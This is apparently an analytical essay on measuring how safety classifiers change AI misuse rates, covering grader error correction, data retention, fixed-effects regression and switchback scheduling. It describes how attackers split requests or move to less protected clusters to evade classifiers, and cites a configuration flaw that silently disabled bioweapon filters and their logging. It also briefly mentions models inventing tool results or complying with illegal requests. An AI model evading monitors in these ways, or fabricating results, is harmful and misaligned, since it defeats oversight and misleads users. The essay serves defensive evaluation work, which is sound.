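A misuse rate divides the count of completed misuse by a denominator, and a new classifier can change some denominators. The number of attempts is probably the most misleading one, because people who are blocked may try again. Suppose ten people each want one scam script. Under the old classifier, they all succeed on the first try, so there are 10 successes in 10 attempts. Under the new one, each person is blocked four times and then succeeds, so there are 10 successes in 50 attempts. The success rate falls from 100 to 20 percent, even though all ten people still get a script.

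Dividing by requests gives heavy automated use too much influence. A coding agent can send hundreds of requests for one task, so if a large customer starts using such agents, misuse per request can fall sharply while the amount of misuse stays the same. Dividing by accounts gives heavy use too little influence, because an account that obtained one prohibited answer counts the same as one that obtained a thousand. If the new classifier leads to faster bans, an operator who replaces each banned account will also use more accounts to get the same answers, which changes both the number of misusing accounts and the total number of accounts.

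The number of conversations is a reasonable compromise for the denominator. Misuse is so rare that even if every blocked attacker started several new conversations, the total number of conversations would barely change. A classifier with many false positives could still change the total by making honest users start again or leave. As a check, the developer can instead divide each cluster's completed misuse by its average traffic before the experiment, which the new classifier can't affect.

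The developer also has to decide what counts as one conversation. This is usually obvious in a chat app, but software that uses the API typically resends the earlier messages with every request, so the developer must work out which requests belong together. The choice matters more when attackers retry after being blocked. Five attempts at one goal count as five conversations if the attacker starts a new one each time, but may count as one if they stay in the same conversation. It is safer to group all of an account's attempts at the same goal within a day into one episode, and to record whether the episode ended in success.

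Some misuse is spread over so many requests that no single conversation looks harmful. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report on the dangers its models pose, explains that Anthropic wants to keep business customers' conversations for 30 days partly for this reason. Each request behind a hacking campaign or the development of a biological weapon can look innocent even though the sequence is suspicious. Anthropic says it has caught several real attacks on customers, made through compromised accounts or keys, only by looking across many requests over time. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says that stopping sophisticated misuse can require investigating "patterns across many users and interactions". It aims to automate such investigations by January 2027, beginning with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

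If a switchback uses short periods, an operation that lasts two weeks will run partly under each classifier. The developer can count each piece of prohibited help in the period when the user received it, but the grader may recognise that help as prohibited only after reading the account's conversations from other periods. The grader should therefore see the same length of history for every sampled conversation, without seeing which classifier was running. A grader that reads each conversation in isolation will miss operations that are recognisable only from several conversations. It will miss them under both classifiers, and may miss more under the new one if attackers respond to a stricter classifier by splitting up their requests.

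### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Even a fixed grader that doesn't know the version will make mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of completed misuse that it labels as misuse, and its specificity is the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves unlabelled. If the true rate is a fraction of all conversations, then

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

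The first part is the misuse that the grader catches, and the second is the other conversations that it mislabels. Rearranging gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

In the table, completed misuse falls 40 percent, from 20 per 100,000 conversations under the old classifier to 12 under the new one. A grader with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99.99 percent would show a fall of only about 25 percent. Under the old classifier, it would find an average of 16 of the 20 cases and mislabel about 10 of the other 99,980 conversations as misuse, for an observed rate of about 26 per 100,000. Under the new one, it would find an average of 9.6 of the 12 cases and again mislabel about 10 conversations, for an observed rate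 of about 19.6.

Putting the old classifier's observed rate into the formula recovers the true one:

(0.00026 + 0.9999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9999 − 1) = 0.00016 / 0.7999 ≈ 0.0002, or 20 per 100,000

Misuse is so rare that even with a specificity of 99.99 percent, about half of the grader's positive labels under the new classifier are wrong. If the specificity were 99.9 percent, the observed rates would be about 116 and 110, and the same 40 percent fall would look like 5 or 6 percent.

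The absolute effect is easier to recover than the percentage. The two observed rates differ by 6.4 per 100,000, and the false positives cancel out because they are the same on both sides. Dividing 6.4 by 0.7999 gives the true difference of 8. To calculate the percentage, the developer also needs to know how many false positives there are, and estimating that takes a lot of checking. Suppose experts read 100,000 conversations without any completed misuse and find that the grader mislabelled 10. Because of chance, the long-run average could still be anywhere from about 5 to 18. At 5, the corrected rates would be about 26 and 18, a fall of 30 percent. At 18, they would be about 10 and 2, a fall of 80 percent. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that misuse fell by 8 cases per 100,000 but have little idea of the percentage.

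Making the grader stricter reduces false positives but usually lowers sensitivity too. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of Claude for bad behaviour by the model, and a second stage filters out false alarms. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), that stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but, in two cases, also discarded most of the true positives.

Sensitivity is also hard to measure, since it depends on misuse that the grader missed. In the example, the grader misses 4 cases in every 100,000 conversations under the old classifier, so experts would have to read roughly 100,000 cleared conversations to find those 4. The developer could instead measure how many misuse conversations written by its own testers the grader catches. That takes far less work, but real attackers may be better than the testers at disguising their requests.

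### When the grader is more accurate under one version

The correction assumes that the grader is equally accurate under both versions. If it isn't, the developer can find an effect where none exists. Suppose completed misuse stays at 20 per 100,000 under the new classifier, but attackers disguise their requests more carefully, which lowers the grader's sensitivity from 80 to 60 percent. The observed rate drops from 26 to 22. A developer that still assumes a sensitivity of 80 percent will calculate a corrected rate of 15 and conclude that misuse has fallen by a quarter.

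A change in the grader's false positives can produce the same error. Both the grader and the classifier can mistake some harmless conversations for misuse, such as one in which a bank employee asks for sample scam messages to train colleagues. If the new classifier blocks more of these conversations, the grader has fewer of them to mislabel. A drop in false positives from 10 per 100,000 to 6 would also lower the observed rate from 26 to 22 without preventing any misuse, and the developer would count the extra wrongful blocks as a safety benefit.

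The best protection is to measure the grader's accuracy separately for each version, using experts who also don't know which version was running. Experts can check only a limited number of conversations, so the developer should also calculate how large a difference in accuracy would explain the whole result. If misuse had stayed at 20 and false positives at 10, the grader's sensitivity would have to fall from 80 to 48 percent to produce an observed rate of 19.6. If the experts have also checked the false positives and can rule out a fall that large, at least part of the improvement is real.

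### How one setting switched off a safeguard and its records

A failure at Anthropic shows how a change to a safeguard can also change what the company records. Like other developers, Anthropic pays people to talk to its models and rate the answers, then uses the results in training. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on any of this traffic between May 2025, when it first deployed models with those safeguards, and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports about 133 million exchanges involving roughly 50,000 people. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but for many of them the screening could not have stopped even the less sophisticated kind of attacker Anthropic worries about. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations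 with the models.

The cause was a software setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer. Anyone who had used those logs to compare contractors with ordinary customers would have found no recorded misuse among the contractors, who were the ones without protection.

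Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could search them later. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that a person had sent during the affected period and flagged harmful biological content. It rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers so that the company can fix the weaknesses. Staff then read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming group. They found nothing clearly worrying, although a few conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

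This is only partly reassuring. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, the reasoning is that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. But reading the flagged transcripts shows only how many flags were wrong. To estimate how much the search missed, staff would need to read a sample of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 cleared, or check what share of the known harmful red-teaming conversations it flagged.

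The red-teaming transcripts are also a weak point. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's conversations would have been among the 378 that looked legitimate, and staff read 30 of those.

The eleven months without classifiers can't show the classifiers' effect, because nobody randomly assigned the contractors to go without them and no similar group of contractors had them during the same months. Comparing the contractors with customers would mix the classifiers' effect with differences between people paid to rate answers and people using Claude for their own purposes. Comparing the contractors before and after April 2026 would be a little better, but their tasks and the models they used may have changed too. Neither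 comparison could reveal much anyway, because the search results contained so little misuse.

Anthropic revised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and wrote that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi also thinks undiscovered gaps of this kind are the main worry. A switchback would be especially vulnerable to them because its software repeatedly turns one classifier off and another on. If the switch also changed what the system stored, the recorded misuse rate would rise and fall with the assigned classifier, and this regular pattern would look like strong evidence of an effect. Before the experiment, the developer should send harmless test conversations through every cluster under both versions and confirm that each one reaches the grader's records. It should repeat the test after every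 switch.

### Customers whose conversations the developer does not keep

A grader can't label conversations that nobody has stored. Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses. This gap affects some clusters much more than others. Anthropic retains conversations on its consumer plans, but organisations can have zero retention through Anthropic's own platform or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If each cloud platform were a cluster, the developer might measure misuse well in one cluster and barely at all in another.

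As long as the same customers are missing under both classifiers, their absence doesn't bias the estimate for everyone else. But the developer wants to know the effect on all traffic. Suppose it can grade three quarters of conversations and finds 8 fewer cases of completed misuse per 100,000 with the new classifier. It can't tell from the graded data what happened in the missing quarter. If the effect there is the same, the overall effect is also −8. If the new classifier has no effect there, the overall effect is −6. If blocked attackers move to accounts the developer can't see, so that misuse there rises by 8 per 100,000, the overall effect is −4.

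AI companies have begun to reduce this blind spot. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had introduced 30-day retention for business customers who wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. The requirement also applies when customers use the models through other companies' clouds, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. But if a switchback runs for 28 days, the developer has only about two days after it ends to grade the first day's conversations before they expire. Grading in weekly batches, each with conversations from both versions in random order, would be safer.

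Anthropic has since offered an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta on 24 November 2026. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as a way for zero-retention customers to spot misuse spread across many requests. The conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage, and the customer investigates the alerts internally (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). OpenAI is testing Private Safety Processing, which also looks for patterns across related interactions but, according to Axios, sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal.

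These systems could help a switchback measure misuse that is otherwise invisible, but their alerts differ from a grader's labels. The companies built them to catch misuse and will presumably keep improving them, so an update during an experiment could change the count. If customers decide which alerts are genuine, a bank and a software firm may apply different standards, and either may be slow to report that its own employee was responsible. Comparing each customer only with itself would remove stable differences in standards, but the developer would still have no way to check the labels.

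The rollout could also change which conversations the developer can measure. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic is introducing the system in phases, and that eligible customers have zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system reaches them. Customer-owned storage and fully automated review are both optional. A cluster's measured misuse rate could therefore rise during an experiment because some customers' conversations had become visible to the developer. Before the first switch, the developer should fix the list of customers whose conversations it will grade, and it should exclude any customer whose arrangements change before the last switch.

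A more ambitious solution would be to run the experiment's own grader inside the customer's storage and return only the number of conversations graded and the number labelled as misuse in each period. The developer could then use the same frozen grader everywhere without seeing any conversation. The developer would still need some customers to let experts check a sample of the labels, because a grader that is accurate on consumer chats may be much less accurate on a company's internal documents and code.

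## Two-way fixed effects and changes over time

The third premise is that the analysis can remove changes over time that all clusters share, such as the spread of a new jailbreak. It does this by comparing clusters that have different classifier versions at the same time.

The usual method is a regression called two-way fixed effects. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille report in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) that 26 of 100 highly cited papers in the *American Economic Review* use it. They and others have also found serious faults in the method, but some of these largely disappear in a well-balanced switchback.

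### The model

The model describes the misuse rate of cluster n in period s as a sum of four terms:

Yₙₛ = αₙ + λₛ + βDₙₛ + εₙₛ

The cluster constant, αₙ, covers everything about the cluster that stays the same throughout the experiment, such as a region's persistently high level of fraud. The period constant, λₛ, covers whatever raises or lowers misuse by the same amount in every cluster during that period. D is 1 when the cluster has the new classifier and 0 when it has the old one, so β is the effect of the new classifier. The error, ε, is everything else, including events in a single cluster and random variation in which conversations the grader samples.

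To estimate β, the developer first removes the constants. From each misuse rate it subtracts the cluster's average and the period's average, then adds back the overall average, which it would otherwise have subtracted twice. Both constants cancel out:

Yₙₛ − Ȳₙ − Ȳₛ + Ȳ = β(Dₙₛ − D̄ₙ − D̄ₛ + D̄) + adjusted error

The left side is the adjusted misuse rate, and the bracket on the right is the adjusted treatment. The estimate of β is the slope of the line that best fits the adjusted misuse rate against the adjusted treatment. To calculate it, the developer multiplies the two adjusted values for each cluster-period, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared adjusted treatments.

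### A worked example

Suppose that, under the old classifier, Cluster A starts with a misuse rate of 20 and Cluster B with 30. Shared events add 0, 5, 10 and 15 to both clusters' rates in the four periods, and the new classifier lowers the rate by 8. The clusters alternate between the two classifiers in opposite order.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
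| Cluster A | New: 12 | Old: 25 | New: 22 | Old: 35 | 23.5 |
| Cluster B | Old: 30 | New: 27 | Old: 40 | New: 37 | 33.5 |
| Average | 21 | 26 | 31 | 36 | 28.5 |

In Cluster A, the misuse rate averages 17 with the new classifier and 30 with the old one, an apparent effect of −13. In Cluster B, the averages are 32 and 35, an apparent effect of −3. Misuse was rising throughout. Cluster A always had the new classifier one period before the old one, so the trend made the new classifier look better by 5. Cluster B had them in the opposite order, so the trend made the new classifier look worse by 5.

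For Cluster A in period 1, the adjusted misuse rate is 12 − 23.5 − 21 + 28.5 = −4. The same calculation gives −4 wherever the new classifier was running and 4 wherever the old one was. The adjusted treatment is 0.5 with the new classifier and −0.5 with the old. The adjusted rate therefore falls by 8 when the adjusted treatment rises by 1, so the estimate is −8, which is the true effect.

The regression becomes useful when the schedule is uneven. With the even schedule here, averaging −13 and −3 also gives −8. But if B had kept the old classifier in period 4, its rate would have been 45. The simple averages would then be 20.3 with the new classifier and 35 with the old one, an apparent effect of −14.7, while the regression would still give −8.

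### When every cluster switches together

Now suppose both clusters have the new classifier in periods 1 and 3 and the old one in periods 2 and 4. Cluster A's rates are still 12, 25, 22 and 35, and Cluster B's become 22, 35, 32 and 45. An effect of −8 with shared events of 0, 5, 10 and 15 fits these numbers exactly. So does an effect of zero with shared events of −8, 5, 2 and 15. The adjusted treatment is zero in every cluster-period, so the regression can't estimate the effect, and running the experiment for longer on the same pattern wouldn't help.

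This can also happen in only some periods. In the earlier example with two regions, both had the old classifier on day 3 and the new one on day 4. The adjusted treatment is zero on those days, so the regression uses only days 1 and 2. The estimate is still −2.5, and a police operation that lowered misuse equally in both regions on day 4 would not change it, but the developer loses the use of half of its data.

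This makes it harder to measure organised misuse, for which a single cluster otherwise seems a good choice. With only one cluster, the whole experiment switches at once, so the developer can't use period constants. It can use coarser adjustments instead. *Experiment Rigor for Switchback Experiment Analysis* (Sneider, 2019) reports that DoorDash's analysts tried adjusting for time of day, week number and region. Adjustments like these remove regular patterns, but not the effect of a one-off event such as the appearance of a new jailbreak. Two clusters on opposite schedules allow a full set of period constants, but one of them always has the old classifier, so attackers can always move to that cluster.

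### Shocks that hit one cluster

Suppose a jailbreak that works in only one language raises Cluster A's rate in period 3 of the worked example from 22 to 34. Cluster B's rate doesn't change, so the period constants can't remove the increase, and the estimated effect shrinks from −8 to −5. If the same jailbreak had appeared in period 2, when A had the old classifier, the estimate would have been −11.

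In a balanced design with N clusters and S periods, a shock to one cluster-period moves the estimate by 2/(NS) times the size of the shock. That is a quarter of the shock in this example, but only 1/280 of it with 20 clusters and 28 periods. If the developer assigns versions at random, each shock is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate.

Real clusters have many such shocks, and some last for several periods. Pankratev (2026), in *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments*, simulated switchbacks at a company like DoorDash. In the simulated data, stable differences between clusters made up 5 percent of the variation among individual observations, and differences between hours made up 3 percent. Cluster and period constants would remove both, but not the shocks specific to one cluster in one hour, which made up another 20 percent. The rest was individual noise, which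 mostly averaged out because each cluster-hour had about 180 observations. In an analysis without constants, the three shared sources of variation accounted for more than 99.5 percent of the uncertainty about the effect. Misuse is much rarer than late deliveries, so random variation in the counts would matter more in a classifier experiment.

With ten or fewer clusters, the simulation's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect only about 82 percent of the time. The standard method of calculating these intervals is reliable only with many clusters. An AI developer that uses products or cloud platforms as its clusters may have only three or four, so the usual margin of error would probably be too narrow.

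Taking recent outcomes into account when assigning versions can reduce the noise. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (Zeng, Adjaho and colleagues, 2026) proposes drawing each period's assignment at random, and redrawing it if the clusters due to get the new version had very different recent outcomes from the others. In the paper's simulations, this made estimates more precise when past outcomes predicted later ones. It would help with a two-week fraud campaign, but not with one that is over in a day.

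### Weekly cycles

Differences between clusters that repeat are more dangerous than isolated shocks. Suppose a coding tool has a misuse rate of 20 all week, while a chat app's rate rises from 30 on weekdays to 40 at weekends. Suppose also that the new classifier has no effect, and that it runs on the coding tool on weekdays and on the chat app at weekends.

If each run of weekdays and each weekend counts as one period, the chat app's rate rises by 10 when it gets the new classifier, and the coding tool's rate stays the same when it loses that classifier. The regression takes half the difference between these changes and gives an effect of +5. Repeating the same schedule for a year would give the same wrong answer with a narrower margin of error. Swapping the two products' schedules every other week would correct the estimate to zero.

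In *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024), Xiong, Chin and Taylor compared designs using historical data from a ride-sharing platform. Balancing the daily and weekly cycles between the two versions improved the estimates more than choosing how often or exactly when to switch. Their best design switched half as often on average as the platform's existing one and had 33 percent less mean squared error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth). Ride-sharing has strong commuting peaks, so the gain could be smaller for misuse. A developer would need to measure the cycles in misuse, because an organised group's working hours may not match those of ordinary users.

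The developer could also replace each cluster's constant with seven, one for each day of the week. With four clusters over four weeks, it would then estimate 28 cluster constants instead of 4 from only 112 cluster-periods. Balancing the schedule in advance removes the same bias without the extra constants.

### Effects that vary

The model has a single β, but a classifier may work better in one cluster than in another. Suppose the new classifier lowers misuse by 8 in Cluster A and by 4 in Cluster B. In the worked example, the estimate would be −13 from Cluster A alone and +1 from Cluster B alone. The regression would give −6, which is the correct average of the two clusters' effects.

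It does not always give the correct average. In *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018), de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille showed that the regression estimates a weighted sum of the effects in all the treated cluster-periods, and that some of the weights can be negative. When the clusters are of equal size, each weight is proportional to

1 − D̄ₙ − D̄ₛ + D̄

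where D̄ₙ is the share of periods in which the cluster has the treatment, D̄ₛ is the share of clusters that have it in that period, and D̄ is the share of all cluster-periods with the treatment. The formula assumes that, without the treatment, outcomes in all the clusters would have moved in parallel, and that there is no carryover.

Their example is a staggered rollout over three periods. An early group gets the treatment in periods 2 and 3, and a late group gets it only in period 3. The regression weights the treatment effects by 1 for the early group in period 2, ½ for the late group in period 3 and −½ for the early group in period 3. If those effects are 1, 1 and 4 respectively, the estimate is 1 + ½ − 2 = −½, which is negative even though the treatment raised the outcome in all three cases.

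This happens because, when the late group switches, the regression compares it with the early group, which already has the treatment. The treatment's effect on the early group grows from 1 to 4 in that period, and the regression subtracts this growth as if it were a trend shared by both groups. If a developer rolled out a classifier region by region and improved it along the way, the regression could therefore make a useful classifier appear to increase misuse. Negative weights are common in practice. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille re-examined a study of newspapers and voter turnout and found that a closely related regression gave negative weights to 4,605 of 10,077 effects.

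In a balanced switchback, each cluster has the new classifier in half the periods, and half the clusters have it in each period. The weight on each treated cluster-period is then proportional to 1 − ½ − ½ + ½ = ½, so they all count equally. When cluster A loses the new classifier and cluster B gains it, their misuse rates move in opposite directions. The difference between the two changes is the sum of the two effects, and half of that sum is the average effect.

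Treating half of all cluster-periods does not guarantee this. In a four-period experiment, coin tosses might give Cluster A the new classifier in periods 1, 2 and 3, and Cluster B only in period 1. Half of the eight cluster-periods are then treated, but the weight for A in period 1 is −½, and the other three weights are ½ each. If the new classifier stops a wave of attacks in A in period 1, its effect there might be −8, compared with −2 elsewhere. The regression would give 4 − 1 − 1 − 1 = +1, even though the new classifier lowered misuse every time. The weights depend only on the schedule, so the developer can calculate them before the first switch and reject any schedule with negative weights.

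De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille also propose a different estimator, which compares clusters that switch with clusters that keep the same version over the same two periods. It can't replace the regression in the worked example, because both clusters switch every time. It would work in a larger switchback, but it ignores some of the data, and a cluster that now has the old classifier may still be affected by its recent time with the new one.

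For a balanced schedule, the ordinary regression seems the better choice. *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) finds that even for staggered rollouts, the regression is likely to be unbiased and considerably more precise than the alternatives if the effect develops over time in the same way in early and late groups.

### Shocks that multiply instead of adding

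Imai and Kim, in *On the Use of Two-Way Fixed Effects Regression Models for Causal Inference*, make a different criticism. To find the effect for Cluster A in period 1, the developer needs to know what A's misuse rate would have been in that period with the old classifier. No other observation comes from both the same cluster and the same period, so the regression estimates this rate by adding A's average in its other periods to B's rate in period 1, then subtracting B's average in its other periods.

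In the worked example this gives 27.3 + 30 − 34.7 = 22.7, although the true number is 20. The result is too high because the averages mix periods with the old and new classifiers. The regression corrects for the mixing by dividing the apparent effect, 12 − 22.7 = −10.7, by 4/3, which gives −8.

Two-way fixed effects regression only works if cluster and period differences add together, so that an event that adds 10 cases in a quiet cluster also adds 10 in a busy one. Misuse may well behave differently. Suppose the new classifier has no effect, and a popular new jailbreak doubles misuse from 20 to 40 cases in Cluster A and from 40 to 80 in Cluster B. If A had the new classifier before the jailbreak and B had it afterwards, the regression gives an effect of +10 cases. With the opposite order, it gives −10.

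Taking logarithms of the misuse rates would solve this, because doubling a rate always adds the same amount to its logarithm. But a small cluster may have no recorded misuse on some days, and zero has no logarithm. A Poisson regression, which is designed for counts, allows zeros and can use the same cluster and period constants. It would estimate a percentage change in misuse instead of a number of cases.

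Imai and Kim mainly consider data in which nobody randomised the treatment. A government may raise the minimum wage because of local conditions that also affect employment, and the regression has to remove the effect of those conditions. In a switchback, a coin flip determines the treatment, so the errors of +10 and −10 are equally likely and average to zero.

*Panel Experiments and Dynamic Causal Effects* (Bojinov, Rambachan and Shephard, 2020) derives what the regression estimates in a randomised experiment with many units. The formula includes the immediate effects of treatment, a term for carryover, and a term for outcomes that don't follow the cluster and period constants. The last term multiplies the outcomes by the expected adjusted treatment, which is zero if every cluster has the same chance of getting the new classifier in every period. The term then disappears, however badly the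 constants describe misuse.

The chances don't have to be equal, as long as the developer knows them. *Double-Robust Two-Way-Fixed-Effects Regression For Panel Data* (Arkhangelsky, Imbens and colleagues, 2021) shows how to reweight the clusters so that the estimate approaches the true average effect without assuming parallel trends. This still requires assuming that there is no carryover.

Both results depend on having many clusters. They are quite reassuring for a developer with 50 regions, but a developer with two products will run only one experiment, and its estimate could be off by 10 in either direction.

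### Other changes during the experiment

A developer rarely changes only its classifier. Over four weeks it might also update a model, start banning accounts more quickly or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. If such a change reaches every cluster on the same day and has the same effect in each, the period constants remove that effect from the estimate.

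If another safety change reaches different clusters at different times, adding it to the regression as a second treatment may not correct for it. In *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments* (2020), de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille found that when effects vary, the estimate for one treatment can include part of the other's effect. Leaving the second treatment out can also cause bias, even if the two are uncorrelated, though sometimes less than including it. The developer would do better to postpone other safety changes until the experiment ends, or to launch each one everywhere at the start of a period.

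### How much rates drift in practice

OpenAI has published some evidence on how much a model's behaviour varies from week to week. In July 2026, Williams and colleagues reported how often ChatGPT misbehaved in each of 20 ways while successive GPT-5 models were in use. They measured each change in rate as a ratio, so doubling and halving both counted as a change of 2. The median change within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model's deployment to the next, but above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger.

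The study covers about 1.3 million conversations, but the weekly comparison leaves out GPT-5.4, which accounts for about 700,000 of them. Some of the variation must also be chance. OpenAI sampled about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5's 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. A misbehaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 responses would appear once or twice in a typical week, and its measured rate could easily double or halve by chance. OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during the deployments, which caused part of the variation within them.

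Most of the 20 categories describe the model's conduct, such as inventing tool results, rather than misuse by users. A few come close to measuring completed misuse. The rate at which the models complied with requests about non-violent illegal conduct fell from 31.0 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5 to 23.6, 13.2 and 11.4 with the next three models studied. These figures exclude enterprise customers and the API, where much organised misuse takes place.

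For a switchback, it matters whether rates drift together in different clusters, but the study can't show this because it treats ChatGPT's traffic as a single group. Period constants could easily account for a system-prompt update that reached every user at once and had a similar effect everywhere, but not for a scam that became popular in one country.

### Testing the regression on old data

A developer can investigate this with its own records by choosing several weeks when the classifier didn't change, assigning each cluster a made-up schedule of "old" and "new" periods, and running the regression as if the experiment had taken place. The true effect is zero, so any effect the regression estimates is an error.

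Sneider ran this kind of test on a few weeks of DoorDash's deliveries. An analysis that treated every delivery as independent produced false positives in 62 percent of the simulated experiments, when the rate should have been about 5 percent. Deliveries in the same region and time window share weather and traffic, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent deliveries would. A multilevel model, which accounts for those shared conditions, produced false positives in only 3 percent of the experiments.

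An AI developer could repeat the exercise with a thousand made-up schedules. If 95 percent of the false effects fell between −3 and 3 cases per 100,000 conversations, a real effect of −8 would stand out and one of −2 would not. The developer could also use the test to compare designs, for example by checking whether regions or products drift more closely together. The grader would need to label a sample of conversations from those weeks before any retention limit deletes them. The test can't measure how attackers will react to the switching, because there was none in the old data.

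## Fixed and random switching schedules

Before the first switch, the developer has to schedule when each classifier will run. Two of the six premises depend on this schedule: that the assignment is unrelated to what the misuse rate would have been anyway, and that no one anticipates future assignments. Strict alternation, the most obvious schedule, can violate both.

### When the schedule matches a cycle

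Suppose a developer switches its whole service between the old and new classifiers every day, so the schedule repeats every two days, and that the new classifier has no effect on misuse. The misuse rate is 20 per 100,000 conversations on every day except Sunday, when a fraud group is busiest and the rate rises to 48.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
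| Week 1 | New: 20 | Old: 20 | New: 20 | Old: 20 | New: 20 | Old: 20 | New: 48 |
| Week 2 | Old: 20 | New: 20 | Old: 20 | New: 20 | Old: 20 | New: 20 | Old: 48 |

After one week, the rate averages 27 with the new classifier and 20 with the old one, so the new classifier seems to have raised misuse by 7. An error of that size would almost hide a real reduction of 8. After two weeks, both averages are 24 and the error is gone, because a week has an odd number of days, so the second week reverses the first week's schedule. A developer that restarted the pattern every Monday would keep measuring an increase of 7, however long the experiment ran.

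Switching at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. is worse because a day contains two such periods, so the new classifier always runs during the same shift. If the rate is 18 by day and 30 by night with either classifier, the developer will find an effect of −12 or +12, depending on which version it started with, and running the experiment for more weeks won't correct the error. Hu gives a similar example from ride-sharing, where a platform that switches every hour has the same version from 8 to 9 every morning and can mistake the morning peak for an effect.

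A balanced calendar fixes this by running each version equally often in every part of the cycle. Here the developer can swap the versions between the day and night shifts each day. After 14 days, each version has run one day shift and one night shift on every day of the week.

A balanced calendar accounts only for cycles that the developer knows about. If the enforcement team bans suspicious accounts every other night, or another team's experiment also alternates daily, misuse may rise and fall on the same schedule as the classifier changes. Hu notes that every fixed period length is vulnerable to some cycle. In simulations, strict alternation gave very accurate estimates for most cycle lengths and very poor ones for the few that matched the schedule. When a cycle does match, running the experiment longer doesn't remove the error.

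### What random assignment adds

If the developer instead tosses a coin each morning to choose the version, a hidden cycle in misuse is as likely to favour one version as the other, and its influence tends to shrink as the number of days grows. Random assignment also provides a basis for significance tests. If the choice of classifier made no difference, the misuse rates would have been the same under any schedule, so the developer can check how often randomly drawn schedules give a difference as large as the one it found. Strict alternation allows only two schedules, one starting with each version, which is too few for this check.

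Tossing a coin for each day can still produce an unbalanced schedule. In a four-week experiment, there is a one-in-eight chance that all four Sundays get the same version. To prevent this, the developer can randomly assign two Sundays to the new version and two to the old, and do the same for every other day of the week. This guarantees balance and still leaves 6⁷, or 279,936, possible schedules.

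Randomizing the schedule doesn't prevent bias if staff who know the schedule plan other safety work around it. For example, if the enforcement team saves its ban sweeps for days with the old classifier to make up for the weaker protection, misuse on those days will fall and the new classifier will look less useful than it is. The people who run other safeguards should therefore not see the schedule.

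### The minimax design

Bojinov and colleagues worked out when to toss the coin if each assignment can affect outcomes for up to m further periods. Their estimate uses a period only if the same version was running in that period and in the m periods before it. Tossing the coin in every period gives many independent assignments, but few periods qualify: only a quarter on average when m = 2. Tossing it less often gives longer runs of the same version but fewer independent comparisons.

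They settled this trade-off with a minimax rule, choosing the schedule whose largest possible mean squared error, across all possible outcomes, was smallest. They assumed that outcomes stay within some limit and can reach it in any period. In the worst case, the outcome is at its limit in every period under both versions, so the treatment has no effect and all of the error comes from chance differences in how much usable data each version gets.

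The best schedule uses a fair coin. If the experiment lasts nm periods, where n is at least 4, the developer tosses the coin at the start of periods 1, 2m + 1, 3m + 1 and so on, up to (n − 2)m + 1. The first and last stretches last 2m periods and the others last m. With 12 periods and m = 2, the tosses come in periods 1, 5, 7 and 9. One possible result is:

| | Periods 1–4 | Periods 5–6 | Periods 7–8 | Periods 9–12 |
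|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | New | Old | Old | New |
| Usable periods | 3 and 4 | None | 7 and 8 | 11 and 12 |
| Weight | 2 | None | 4 | 2 |

Each weight is 1 divided by the probability of getting that run of assignments. Period 3 is usable for the new classifier if one toss comes up "new", which has a probability of ½, so its weight is 2. Period 7 is usable for the old classifier only if two tosses come up "old", which has a probability of ¼, so its weight is 4. The developer adds up the weighted misuse rates for the new classifier, subtracts those for the old one, and divides by 10, the number of periods after the first two:

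[2(Y₃ + Y₄ + Y₁₁ + Y₁₂) − 4(Y₇ + Y₈)] / 10

If the rate in the usable periods is always 12 with the new classifier and 20 with the old one, this gives (96 − 160) / 10 = −6.4, while the true effect is −8. The average over all 16 possible toss sequences is exactly −8, but a single estimate can be far off. For example, if all four tosses came up "new", there would be no data on the old classifier and the formula would give +38.4.

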